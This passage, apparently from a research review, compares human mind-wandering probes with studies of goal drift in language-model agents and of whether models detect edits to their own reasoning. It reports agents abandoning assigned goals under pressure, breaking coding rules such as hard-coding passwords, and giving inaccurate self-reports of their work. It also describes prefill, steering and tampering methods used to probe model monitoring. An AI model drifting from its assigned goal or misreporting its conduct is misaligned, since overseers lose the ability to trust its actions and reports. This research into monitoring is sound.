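- "How much" probes used a scale from 1 (completely on task) to 5 (completely off task).

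The students first did a version of the SART that used animal and vegetable names and included 45 probes. They then did a flanker task, which included 20 probes and required them to report the direction of an arrow while ignoring the symbols around it. Kane and colleagues compared the probes by how consistent the answers were across the two tasks, how confident students were in their answers, and how well the answers predicted performance and other measures, including executive control, which is the ability to direct one's attention, for example by looking away from a flashing cue.

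| | What | Why | How much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-task reports, SART | 52% | 49% | 48% |
| Off-task reports, flanker task | 45% | 34% | 31% |
| Correlation between the two tasks | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Extra variability in reaction time before off-task reports | 12 ms | 13 ms | 16 ms |
| Success at holding back before on-task reports | 60% | 70% | 68% |
| Success at holding back before off-task reports | 49% | 42% | 39% |
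| Correlation with executive control, SART | −0.32 | −0.16 | −0.22 |
| Correlation with executive control, flanker task | −0.22 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

The figures for "what" probes come from the version with the performance option. For the "how much" probes, Kane and colleagues counted ratings of 3 or more as off task because this threshold gave an off-task rate in the SART similar to the rates from the other probes.

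All three kinds of probe passed several of the tests. Students who reported more wandering in one task also reported more in the other, and their reaction times varied more before off-task reports. The probes differed most in how strongly the answers were related to mistakes. The gap in success rate between on-task and off-task reports was 11 percentage points for "what" probes, 27 for "why" probes and 29 for "how much" probes.

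Answers to the "why" and "how much" probes were more strongly associated with mistakes than answers to the other probes were, probably because students used their mistakes to decide how to answer. Kane and colleagues reached this conclusion by comparing the mistakes with reaction times. Students usually knew when they had pressed the key by mistake, but they could hardly have noticed a change of 12 to 16 milliseconds in how variable their reaction times were. The probes performed about equally well when judged by this variability, so the larger gap in mistakes probably doesn't mean that the "why" and "how much" probes detect wandering better.

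Another problem with the "how much" probes was that some students seemed to use the middle of the scale to express uncertainty rather than a state halfway between on task and off task. Reaction times before ratings of 4 and 5 were significantly more variable than those before ratings of 1, but reaction times before ratings of 2 and 3 were not. The full scale also predicted other measures no better than a division into on task and off task.

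Students reported being on task at about 39% of SART probes when they had no option for thoughts about their performance, compared with 25% when they had one. Without the option, off-task reports rose less, from 51% to 58%. Most people evidently count thoughts about how well they are doing as on task, but some don't, so instructions need to specify how to classify such thoughts.

Kane and colleagues cautiously recommend "what" probes for most laboratory studies. Students were more confident in their off-task answers to these probes, and only these answers correlated significantly with executive control in both tasks. They suspect that having to name a particular kind of thought makes it harder to report a lapse that didn't happen. But the differences between the correlations were not significant by the strict standard the researchers had set, and every student did the tasks in the same order.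 The "what" probes also had more options than the others, including one that suited a student who had just made a mistake, so the experiment can't show that the question's content alone made the difference.

### Evidence that the reports are informative

The strongest evidence for probe-caught reports comes from measures that people can't observe in themselves. Kane and colleagues review studies in which the reports were associated with pupil size, electrical brain activity and variability in reaction times. Off-task reports were also associated with errors that people hadn't detected, so the link between reports and performance can't be entirely due to people noticing a mistake and inferring that their minds had wandered.

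People also report more mind wandering when we would expect it, during easy or slow tasks and as a session goes on. Some of the experiments gave different people different versions of a task, so participants did not know what the researchers were comparing.

Reports given after a task are less informative than answers to probes during it. In Kane and colleagues' experiment, students' answers to probes in one task correlated at about 0.63 with their answers to probes in the other task, but only at about 0.37 with their answers to a questionnaire given immediately after the same task. This suggests that people are better at reporting a recent moment than at summarising many moments.

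These results are all averages over many probes. They show that the reports carry information about wandering, but a single report can still be wrong.

### Does thinking aloud change thought?

If people think aloud, researchers can compare their reports with a transcript, much as they can compare a model's report with its chain of thought. The comparison is useful only if speaking does not change the thoughts. In *Opening the black box*, Garg, Shelat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in people who let their minds wander without a task.

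In the first study, 111 students spent 15 minutes thinking aloud and 15 minutes thinking silently. Only three of the 21 qualities of thought they rated afterwards differed significantly. Thinking aloud was harder, and people reported more private thoughts and more moments when their minds were blank. Only one of 18 topics differed. Fewer people reported thoughts about love and sex when they had to speak. A second study assigned 102 students to one condition or the other. Both groups reported changing topic at 68% of probes, and they did not differ significantly in how often they said they had already noticed the change.

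Speaking during a task may have more effect when people also have to explain themselves. Garg and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that merely voicing thoughts made little difference to task performance, whereas instructions about what to describe or explain affected both performance and the time people took. This is another reason to avoid asking "why" in the middle of a task.

The researchers also used the transcripts to check the reports. In the first study, some students pressed a key whenever they noticed that they had changed topic. About once a minute, they also answered a probe asking whether they had changed topic in the past five seconds. Independent raters marked the topic changes in 38 transcripts. Students who pressed the key more often tended to have more topic changes marked by the raters (r = 0.76), but the share of probes they answered "yes" was unrelated to the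 raters' counts (r = 0.006).

Part of the reason may be that each person received only 9 to 15 probes, each covering five seconds. But people also seem to have said "yes" too readily. While thinking aloud, they caught themselves changing topic about 27 times in 15 minutes, or once every 33 seconds. If changes came at random at that rate, a five-second period would contain one about 14% of the time, yet people said "yes" to 59% of probes. For 59% of periods to contain a change, they would have had to change topic about 160 times in 15 minutes. They may have failed to catch many changes, but they may also have counted changes from well before the five seconds began.

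Being asked about topic changes also raised the number of changes people remembered. Afterwards, participants rated how often they had changed topic on a five-point scale, where 4 meant 20 times. Those who had answered probes and pressed the key averaged 4.09, while those who had done neither averaged 2.74, which corresponds to fewer than 15 changes. The questions may have made people notice more of the changes, or the interruptions may have caused some of the changes.

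## How can researchers establish drift without asking the model?

To score a model's reports of drift, researchers need a record of drift that doesn't depend on those reports. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that when a model's parameters have changed, the changed parameters also produce its description of itself. Similarly, an agent that loses track of its goal within a single run may name the wrong goal when asked, as GPT-4o mini often did in the trading simulation.

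The record can come from the agent's actions, from a judge who reads the transcript, or from something the researcher did to the run.

### The stock-trading test

Arike and colleagues chose a trading simulation because an agent's purchases and sales show which goal it is pursuing, regardless of what it says. Each step is one quarter, in which the agent receives a budget and uses tools to look up emissions and to buy and sell stocks. The researchers sort the stocks in advance into those that serve the assigned goal, such as minimising emissions, and those that serve a competing one, such as maximising profit.

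They then apply four kinds of pressure: the discouraging news, the critical emails, unrelated technical questions that distract the agent, and, once it has begun to drift, favourable articles about its new strategy. Every agent receives the same messages in runs with the same random seed.

The baseline run has the same assigned goal but no pressure. It shows how the agent invests when nothing is pulling it away, including its ordinary mistakes and any money it leaves unspent. The score for drift through action compares the two runs:

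aligned share = money put into stocks that serve the assigned goal ÷ total budget available

action score = aligned share at baseline − aligned share under pressure

If an agent puts 80% of its budget into aligned stocks at baseline and 60% under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If it does better under pressure than at baseline, it scores 0. The researchers ran every condition with 20 seeds and averaged the scores.

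The score for drift through inaction applies when the agent starts with a temporary goal. For example, it might have to maximise profit until its investment firm manages $5 billion, then notice that the firm has reached this figure and return to cutting emissions. By then, more than 95% of its portfolio is in profitable stocks, which it must sell. The inaction score is the proportion of the final portfolio still in those stocks minus the corresponding proportion at baseline, so 30% and 5% would give a score of 0.25. An agent that invests all its new money correctly but keeps its old oil stocks can score 0 for drift through action and still drift through inaction.

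Because these scores subtract the baseline, they isolate the effect of the pressure but miss any drift that happens without it. In the example, the agent invested only 80% in aligned stocks at baseline, and the score treats the missing 20% as normal, whatever the cause.

Replacing negative scores with 0 can also make chance variation look like drift. Suppose pressure has no effect, but half the runs happen to land 4 percentage points below baseline and the other half 4 points above. The average difference is zero, but the average score after the replacement is 0.02. Kaplan checks for noise with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model and should find no difference. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes running an agent many times on the same task, with its tools and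 starting memory fixed, to measure how much it varies before calling any change drift.

The action score doesn't show when an agent drifted, either. With equal budgets and a perfect baseline, an agent that abandons its goal for the last 10 of 30 quarters scores 0.33, and so does one that drifts for the first 10 and then recovers. If both agents say in quarter 25 that they are off task, only the first is right.

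The results are dated, because the four models are from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal, action scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents assigned to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those assigned to minimise emissions. Telling agents to pursue only the assigned goal reduced drift significantly. With that stronger prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of 0 in all 240 runs with a temporary goal, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 quarters. Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores.

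To find out why agents drifted after a temporary goal, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most drift scores fell sharply, so the length of the text did not explain the drift. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replies replaced. Agents may therefore partly copy the pattern of their own earlier turns, although most of the correlations behind this idea were not statistically significant.

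### Drift inherited from another agent

If agents copy patterns, then a transcript that already contains drift should make them drift too. Menon and colleagues tested this with models from 2025, using a score that describes the portfolio in a single quarter:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned holdings − misaligned holdings) ÷ total budget

The total budget here includes earlier investments that the agent could sell. An agent scores 0 with everything in aligned stocks, 1 with everything in misaligned stocks, and 0.25 with 75% in aligned stocks and 25% in misaligned ones. The score can return to 0, so it shows both when an agent drifts and when it recovers.

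Under the original kinds of pressure, except for the distracting questions, GPT-4o mini drifted again. The seven newer models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, stayed at 0 for 30 quarters, with minor fluctuations. Menon and colleagues then had each newer model take over for ten quarters from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted. In other runs, the newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had completed a temporary phase of 16 or 32 quarters and then traded for another ten.

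The researchers also built a hospital simulation, in which the agent has to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones in an emergency-room queue. Drift is the number of wrongly ordered pairs divided by the largest number possible. In a queue of two insured and two uninsured patients, four pairs could be in the wrong order. If one uninsured patient is ahead of both insured ones and the other is behind them, the score is 2/4, or 0.5.

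The table shows which models consistently returned to the assigned goal, with little or no drift remaining, after taking over.

| Model | Trading, pressure | Trading, 16-quarter temporary goal | Trading, 32-quarter temporary goal | Hospital, pressure | Hospital, temporary goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5-mini | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
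| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Qwen3-235B | No | No | No | No | No |

The models that did not recover failed in different ways. In the trading runs with pressure, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally moved the portfolio further from the assigned goal after taking over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but struggled to carry it out. Most models varied a lot between runs. Every takeover under pressure started from the same GPT-4o mini transcript, so another transcript might produce a different ranking.

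The score also counts holdings that a model inherits, so a new agent starts with drift it did not cause, and its score stays high if it does nothing. Even when the holdings are not inherited, an agent may score high only because it misunderstood how much freedom it had. In one run with a temporary goal, Qwen3-235B recognised that it should now maximise profit and identified two weak stocks as candidates for sale, but it kept them because it had received no explicit order to sell.

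### Different kinds of drift

A drift score shows how far an agent has moved from its goal but not what went wrong. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) separates two failures. In commitment drift, the goal no longer appears in the text the model is working from. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model connects it to the wrong object. If an agent has to move a red block, commitment drift might lead it to explore the room instead, while binding drift might lead it to move a blue block.

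Arjmandi tested the distinction on agents playing puzzle games, using software that stored each agent's plan. When the plan store was switched off, the software still worked out what the plan would have been but didn't show it to the agent. An action counted as a binding error if it was the planned action but hit the wrong object, and as abandonment if it matched neither the planned action nor the planned target. Switching off the plan store raised the abandonment rate from 0.00 to 1.00, while the binding error rate stayed at 0.00.

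This is weak evidence for two separate kinds of drift. An agent is unlikely to follow a plan it has never seen, so a high abandonment rate doesn't show that it left its goal. Binding errors could not appear in these scores, because ordinary code controlled which object each action hit. The comparison also used only one game, and only two of the three runs without the plan store produced a usable score. No agent completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs.

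The background plan is still a useful idea because it gives researchers something to compare each action with even when the agent has written no plan. But such a record can also contain errors. An early bug in Arjmandi's software credited 96 actions in one run to the wrong object, which made the agent appear to drift when it had not.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, describe state drift, in which an agent uses outdated or incomplete information although the current version is in its context. In one of their cases, a user mentions setting up a small fish tank for a friend's child, then talks at length about two other tanks. When the user later asks how many tanks they have, including the one for the child, the agent answers two instead of three.

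Fan and colleagues classify a failure as state drift only after ruling out other explanations, such as missing information, a misunderstood question, a badly formatted answer, or faulty reasoning from the correct value. They also require evidence that the information the agent should have used was still in force. In a test that placed all the necessary information in the prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. Judges from two model families both classified 16 of the failures (44%) as state drift.

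Miscounting the tanks is an error but not reasoning drift, because the agent is still answering the question it was given. State drift becomes reasoning drift when the agent's outdated information is about the task itself, for example when a trading agent keeps following a temporary goal after it has ended.

### How well judges agree

Researchers often use language models as judges of drift because reading long transcripts takes people a lot of time. They commonly measure agreement between judges with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance:

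κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fan and colleagues had two people label 12 failures. One labeled one failure as drift and the other labeled three, and they agreed on 10 of the 12, or about 83%. Both said "not drift" so often that chance alone would produce agreement on about 71% of cases. κ is therefore (0.833 − 0.708) ÷ (1 − 0.708), or about 0.43.

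*BenchTrace* (2026) had two models classify what went wrong in agents' runs on six tasks, and *CONSCIENTIA* (2026) had three models judge whether agents in a simulated New York were heading for their destinations coherently and efficiently.

| Study | Question | Judges | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Is it state drift? | Same model, twice | 0.67 |
| Fan and colleagues | Is it state drift? | Two different models | 0.37 |
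| Fan and colleagues | Is it state drift? | Two people | 0.43 |
| Fan and colleagues | What caused the state drift? | Same model, twice | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| *BenchTrace* | What kind of failure is it? | Two different models | 0.23 to 0.64 |
| *CONSCIENTIA* | Is the agent goal-directed? | Pairs from three models | 0.62 to 0.76 |

The κ of 0.67 is doubtful, because Fan and colleagues give the raw agreement for the same comparison as 77.8%, and two judges who agree that often on a yes-or-no question can't reach a κ above about 0.58. Even so, the general pattern is plausible. Judges agree fairly well on whether an agent is pursuing its goal, less well on whether a particular failure is drift, and hardly at all on why it happened.

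Agreement between models doesn't make their labels correct, either. Fan and colleagues' model judge labeled six of the 12 failures as drift, while the two people labeled one and three. The researchers had deliberately included many disputed cases, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary ones. But it still matters for scoring self-reports, because a researcher who accepts a wrong drift label will count a model's correct report of "I did not drift" as a missed detection.

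Judges also have trouble locating a failure. In *BenchTrace*, agreement between the two models ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, where a match required the ranges of steps they marked to overlap by at least half. The start of goal drift may be especially hard to locate because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the drift emerges gradually from actions that each seem plausible.

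A judge that reads an agent's explanations may also be relying on the self-report the researcher wants to check. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Rewording the judges' instructions also changed their verdicts, even when the meaning stayed the same.

Researchers can establish drift by checking the agent's work directly. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests and a rule to follow throughout, such as writing test passwords directly into the code. A pattern search then checked whether the code contained the passwords. The researchers found this more reliable than a model judge that looked for intentional violations.

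The two methods disagreed about some runs without pressure. The pattern search found that GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 increasingly broke the password rule, but the judge did not confirm that they had planned to. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may have just failed to follow the rule. These runs are still worth keeping in a study of self-reports. An agent that drifts without noticing would leave no plan to drift in its transcript, so a judge that looks only for intention would exclude its runs.

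### Natural and induced drift

Drift that arises without an intervention matters most in practice, but it is hard to collect. If one run in a hundred drifts, a researcher needs about 10,000 runs to find 100 examples. A person or an automated grader must then label the runs, and will probably catch obvious cases more often than subtle ones. A sample skewed toward obvious cases could make models look better at noticing drift than they are.

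Researchers can collect more examples by pressuring an agent to drift. The agent still produces the drift itself, sometimes very reliably. When Saebo and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to favour efficiency over security and filled the code with comments arguing for security, its violation rate rose from 0% to 100% by the ninth request. But pressure does not always cause drift, as the newer trading agents showed, so researchers still have to check what the agent did. The persuasive messages might also remind the agent of its assigned goal and make drift easier to notice.

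Prefilling gives researchers more control because they insert irrelevant thoughts into a model's reasoning and so know exactly where the drift begins. The drawback is that the model may be able to tell that it did not write those thoughts. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that models trained further to act as assistants recognise and react to their own text. In one of its experiments, researchers tell the model that there is a 50% chance they wrote the start of its answer, and ask it to look for signs such as unfamiliar phrasing. A model that correctly reports drift after prefilling may have recognised someone else's writing without comparing the text with its task.

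A model can also abandon the inserted text without recognising it as foreign. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a model's tendency to return to its usual behaviour "prefill resistance", and warns that a model may reject harmful text simply because it is harmful. Researchers studying drift should therefore insert harmless off-task text.

Inserted mistakes may also differ from natural ones. Yee and colleagues examined 74 incorrect chains of thought that GPT-4 produced on its own. Only seven contained the kind of error they had inserted in their main experiments, a miscalculation that carried through to later steps. This older result concerns mathematical errors, but it shows that a type of failure researchers induce can occur naturally and still make up only a small share of natural failures.

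Steering experiments let researchers choose when and how strongly to disturb a model. Researchers still have to check whether the text went off task, and the disturbance may affect the activations the model would use to notice drift. If the model reports something unusual, it may have detected the steering rather than the drift.

Menon and colleagues used neither foreign text nor steering. They had an agent trade for 15 quarters to maximise profit, then edited its original system prompt so that its goal appeared to have been minimising emissions all along, and let it continue for ten more quarters. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit.

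In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning wrote, "I've been doing the complete opposite of my mandate!" The trades it had made did conflict with the edited prompt, but its report was wrong about what had happened, because the agent had followed its mandate until the researchers changed it. This method can test whether a model notices a conflict between its work and its task, but not whether it remembers departing from the task, because the model never departed from it.

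To find out what a behavioural test can miss, Kaplan trained models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful, and measured how their behaviour changed. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3.5-9B's activations shifted steadily as the harmful share increased, but its answers changed no more than those of a model trained only on correct advice until that share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its answers shifted steadily too. The experiment concerns lasting changes to a model rather than drift within a run, but it shows that a model can change internally while still behaving normally.

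### When a change of plan is sensible

Richard and colleagues describe a military planning agent that reorders its priorities. The agent may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misunderstood the commander's intent. The new priorities can look the same in both cases, and the researchers consider it an open problem to tell such cases apart.

A drift score measures how far an agent departs from its assigned goal, not whether it behaved well. In the hospital simulation, the agent must place insured patients first regardless of their condition, even though critical patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step. An agent that moves a critical uninsured patient ahead of insured ones receives a higher drift score, although many people would think it right to do so.

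It can also be unclear whether someone with authority has changed the task. In one of Saebo and colleagues' experiments, the system prompt told the agent to send user records without anonymising them, under an authorised agreement. Some comments in the code, written as a mandatory legal notice, banned this with immediate effect. Arike and colleagues avoided direct orders in their pressure messages, but this notice contained one. An agent that obeyed the notice broke its original rule, but may reasonably have believed that the company had changed the policy.

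Fan and colleagues avoid some of this ambiguity by building test scenarios from a list of events, such as a new rule, a temporary exception or a cancelled decision. Software replays the events to calculate the correct answer. Some scenarios include a change that should make no difference, to catch agents that abandon a valid decision too readily. The method works when researchers can state in advance how each event should affect the answer, which is harder for open-ended tasks.

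In less controlled tasks, researchers can record a run and replay it with one thing changed. Richard and colleagues discuss this method for diagnosing changes in behaviour. Suppose an agent changes its plan after receiving a report. If it keeps the old plan when researchers replay the run without the report, the report probably caused the change, provided the difference is larger than the normal variation between runs.

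That still doesn't show that the change was justified. Removing the stakeholders' emails might also stop a trading agent from drifting, but that wouldn't mean the emails gave the agent a good reason to abandon its goal. Researchers need to decide before the run who may change the task and what new information should alter the plan. For example, they could specify that a new emissions forecast may change which stocks the agent buys, but only the fund's managers may change its goal.

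## Do models notice derailed reasoning when asked?

Once researchers know where a model's reasoning left its task, they can ask the model about it, much as psychologists use thought probes to ask readers whether their minds were wandering. Most researchers have used prefilling to place off-task or altered text in the model's reasoning, and few have waited for drift to occur on its own.

### Recognising unhelpful reasoning and recovering from it

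In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Sohee Yang and colleagues used the same passages of unhelpful reasoning in two tests. They first asked a model to judge a passage, then placed it in the model's own reasoning to see whether the model would abandon it. The examples below go with a question that asks for p(8), where p is a polynomial.

| Kind of thought | Where it came from | Example |
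|---|---|---|
| Rambling | Written by the researchers | Announces an answer without ever giving one |
| Irrelevant | A model's reasoning about another question | Discusses photosynthesis |
| Misdirecting | A model's reasoning about a slightly altered question | Works out p(6) |
| Incorrect | A small model's failed attempt at the right question | Concludes that p(8) is 1/9 instead of 3/56 |

All but the incorrect thoughts fit the definition of drift.

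In the judging test, the model saw a question and a thought, and had to say, for example, whether the thought solved that question or a different one. The test covered five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Most of them reliably recognised rambling and irrelevant thoughts. They did somewhat less well on misdirecting thoughts and badly on incorrect ones, which they could catch only by checking the solution. Larger models were generally more accurate. In 89% of its errors on full-length irrelevant thoughts, the smallest model had started solving the question instead of judging the thought, so these errors had little to do with recognition.

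These accuracies are hit rates, because every thought in the main test was unhelpful. The researchers also showed the models correct reasoning but asked only whether it was correct, and the models usually accepted it. So the researchers have no false-alarm rate for the question that matters most for drift, whether the reasoning addresses a different problem.

In the recovery test, the model had to continue from the unhelpful thought and answer the original question. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by as much as 92%. Irrelevant thoughts caused some of the largest drops, although the larger models had recognised them almost perfectly when given them as text to judge.

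Larger models were also worse at recovering from short irrelevant thoughts. When the researchers inserted only the first tenth of such a thought, the smallest model's accuracy was about 1.3 times the largest model's. Two other model families showed a similar pattern. With full-length irrelevant thoughts, models of all sizes did about equally badly.

Yang and colleagues read 60 of the largest model's responses to short irrelevant thoughts, 30 successes and 30 failures. In 16 of the successes, the model recognised in its reasoning that it was working on the wrong question. In one case it wrote, "The initial question was about number theory, not geometry." In nine other successes, its reasoning stayed off task but it returned to the question while writing its answer, and in the remaining five it was right by chance. In 28 of the failures, it continued with the irrelevant problem.

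The model also reconsidered something in 29 of the 30 failures, but it only checked its work on the wrong problem. A remark such as "Wait, let me check" is therefore not necessarily a report of drift.

General encouragement to reconsider did not help much. An instruction to look out for mistakes changed accuracy by −5 to +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted thought raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts, but by only 2 to 13 points for the other types of thought. Even after the larger gains, accuracy was at most about half of what the models achieved without an inserted thought.

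The gap between judging and recovering resembles the gap between probe-caught and self-caught wandering, since the models could make the comparison when asked but often did not make it unprompted. The resemblance is incomplete because the judging test presented the thought as someone else's text. A closer equivalent to a thought probe would be to interrupt a model during the irrelevant problem and ask whether it was still working on the assigned one.

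### Why results on recovery conflict

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed reasoning already under way, and models recovered much more often. They took correct chains of thought from nine open models, cut each off at one of five points, and altered the text before letting the same model continue. One alteration replaced the latest step with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic. They counted a model as recovered if at least five of eight continuations reached the right answer. Most models recovered nearly every time, and larger ones generally did better. One 14-billion-parameter model wrote a few sentences about facial recognition, then broke off with "Wait, I think I went a bit off track there."

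Some models appear in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Von Recum and colleagues argue that the earlier test was less realistic because it included none of the model's own work on the question. In their test, a model that looked back would find at least the start of a correct solution.

Models do not always recover from an interruption, even when they have already started solving the problem. Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, interrupted 15 open models with the first fifth of their own reasoning about a different question, usually after they had begun work on the assigned one. On mathematics questions that every model normally solved, the models recovered 74.9% of the time on average. AM-Thinking-32B, which had the highest scores on standard mathematics tests, recovered only 33.4% of the time, while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B recovered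 98.4%.

The length of the interruption may explain part of the conflict, since von Recum and colleagues replaced only one step, and a fifth of a chain of thought usually contains many. When Li and Goyal trained models on another model's reasoning, using only its correct solutions, the new models still inherited its weakness at recovering. Recovery therefore depends on training as well, and size alone is a poor guide to it.

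These recovery scores depend on the final answer, so they don't measure reporting. Von Recum and colleagues also counted expressions of doubt, which made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed reasoning and became more common after a disturbance. But doubt increased a little even when the inserted step was correct and on topic. In one such case, a model wrote "Wait" and then decided the step was fine.

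### Asking models whether someone changed their reasoning

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, asked models directly about their own reasoning. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, all open models, on 198 graduate-level science questions, 200 questions from a range of subjects and 30 competition mathematics problems. They took chains of thought that each model had written earlier, edited some of them, and placed them back in the model's turn. They used six kinds of edit:

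- inserting one irrelevant sentence, about the Amazon rainforest
- deleting one step
- deleting the second half
- paraphrasing one step
- paraphrasing everything the model would see
- substituting another model's reasoning about the same question

Half of the trials in the detection tests were sham trials, which look the same to the model as the others but contain an unmodified chain of thought. A model that always gave the same answer would therefore be right 50% of the time. The prompt told the model that someone might or might not have modified its chain of thought.

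In some runs, the model received a complete chain of thought and was asked to judge it. In others, it received only the first half and was asked to point out anything suspicious as it continued the reasoning, then give a verdict along with its answer to the question.

Most results were near chance at both points. When the researchers deleted the second half of the reasoning, most results on the two larger sets of questions were not significantly better than guessing. Models generally did best with the rainforest sentence. Asking them to watch for changes while they reasoned usually produced similar or lower accuracy. The researchers also tried two edits without warning the models, deleting half of the reasoning and substituting another model's, and the models commented on neither.

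Results near chance don't rule out a weak ability. With 200 questions, accuracy has to reach about 57% before it differs significantly from 50%, and with 30 questions it has to reach about 68%. Accuracy can also hide differences between models because it combines hits and false alarms. A model with a hit rate of 0.3 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 is 60% accurate, and so is one with rates of 0.6 and 0.4, but their d-primes are about 0.76 and 0.51.

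In a separate test, the researchers told the models how someone had changed one step and asked them to find it. On the 200 mixed questions, the models found the irrelevant sentence 42.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 89.5% (Qwen3-235B) of the time. They found a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few per cent of cases. In one of these rare successes, Kimi K2.5 found a deletion because the reasoning discussed answer options A to G and then skipped to I.

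The rainforest sentence was probably easy to find because it had nothing to do with the question. When Napa and colleagues replaced it with a sentence that was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the previous step, accuracy in the detection test fell well below 50%. Half the trials were modified, so either models flagged intact reasoning more often than altered reasoning, or many of their answers were marked wrong for not following the required format. Either way, there is no sign that they detected the subtler insertion.

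An earlier informal study by Cywiński and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on mathematics problems. According to Napa and colleagues, the models rarely mentioned edits to their reasoning, but were more likely to notice edits that contradicted their instructions or affected a decision. If that pattern holds more widely, models may notice drift more readily than harmless edits, because drift conflicts with the task.

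Most of the edits in Napa and colleagues' experiment, such as paraphrasing the solution or substituting another model's, still addressed the assigned question, so they were not drift. The researchers also asked about tampering rather than about the task. A model could notice that a sentence about the rainforest was off topic and still answer "no" because it assumed it had written the sentence itself. Poor detection of tampering therefore doesn't show that a model would fail to answer "Are you still working on the question?"

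### A model's own reasoning and another model's

A model has privileged access if it has information about its own state that an outside observer with the same visible evidence lacks. Such a model might detect changes to its own reasoning more easily than changes to another model's. Napa and colleagues tested this by repeating two of the edits, deleting the second half and adding an irrelevant sentence, on reasoning that other models had written. They told each model that the reasoning was not its own.

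On the 200 mixed questions, no model did significantly better with its own reasoning than with other models' reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher with other models' reasoning. Napa and colleagues conclude that models detect edits through a general ability to spot odd reasoning, whoever wrote it.

The comparison is not decisive, because privileged access adds little when any attentive reader can see that a solution stops halfway or mentions the Amazon. Replacing the whole chain of thought with another model's was a better test of whether models know their own work, since the other model's reasoning can be sensible. Models were mostly close to chance on that edit too, and some of their successes came from visible inconsistencies. For example, Qwen3-235B noticed that the substituted reasoning had attached the wrong letters to the answer options.

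Models may do better with finished prose. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had six frontier models write stories, had a model alter part of each story, and asked the original writer which part had changed. Accuracy was consistently above the random baseline but varied widely depending on which models wrote and altered the story, which suggests that some models have a more recognisable style than others. An outside reader might also notice these differences, so success at this task does not require privileged access.

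### A test of stronger models

Napa and colleagues could not include the leading proprietary models because their providers do not let users prefill the chain of thought. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* partly got around this restriction by placing text that looked like reasoning at the start of the model's visible answer. It also tried inserting the opening of an ordinary answer, or a complete earlier reply.

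They used harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference. For example, if a model consistently chose indie games over blockbusters, they inserted an argument for blockbusters. After the model continued and made its choice, they asked it whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else.

Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preferences, depending on where the text appeared. It never flagged unaltered text, so its "yes" answers were informative. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it identified 95% of the inserted reasoning. The model can evidently detect more than it reports in response to a plain question, but the 95% figure reflects better detection only if false alarms stayed rare.

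Detecting the inserted text was only weakly correlated with resisting it (0.08 across all the models and kinds of insertion). When the inserted text looked like reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged it and went back towards its usual preference in roughly a quarter of cases. In another 25% it went back towards that preference without flagging the text, and in 11% it flagged the text but went along with it.

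The researchers also asked models about longer agent transcripts, and some of the answers depended on superficial clues. Claude Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added, and its answers changed substantially once the researchers removed them. GPT-5.2 and Gemini models were more likely to claim a transcript as their own if the agent had succeeded at its task. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost every coding transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

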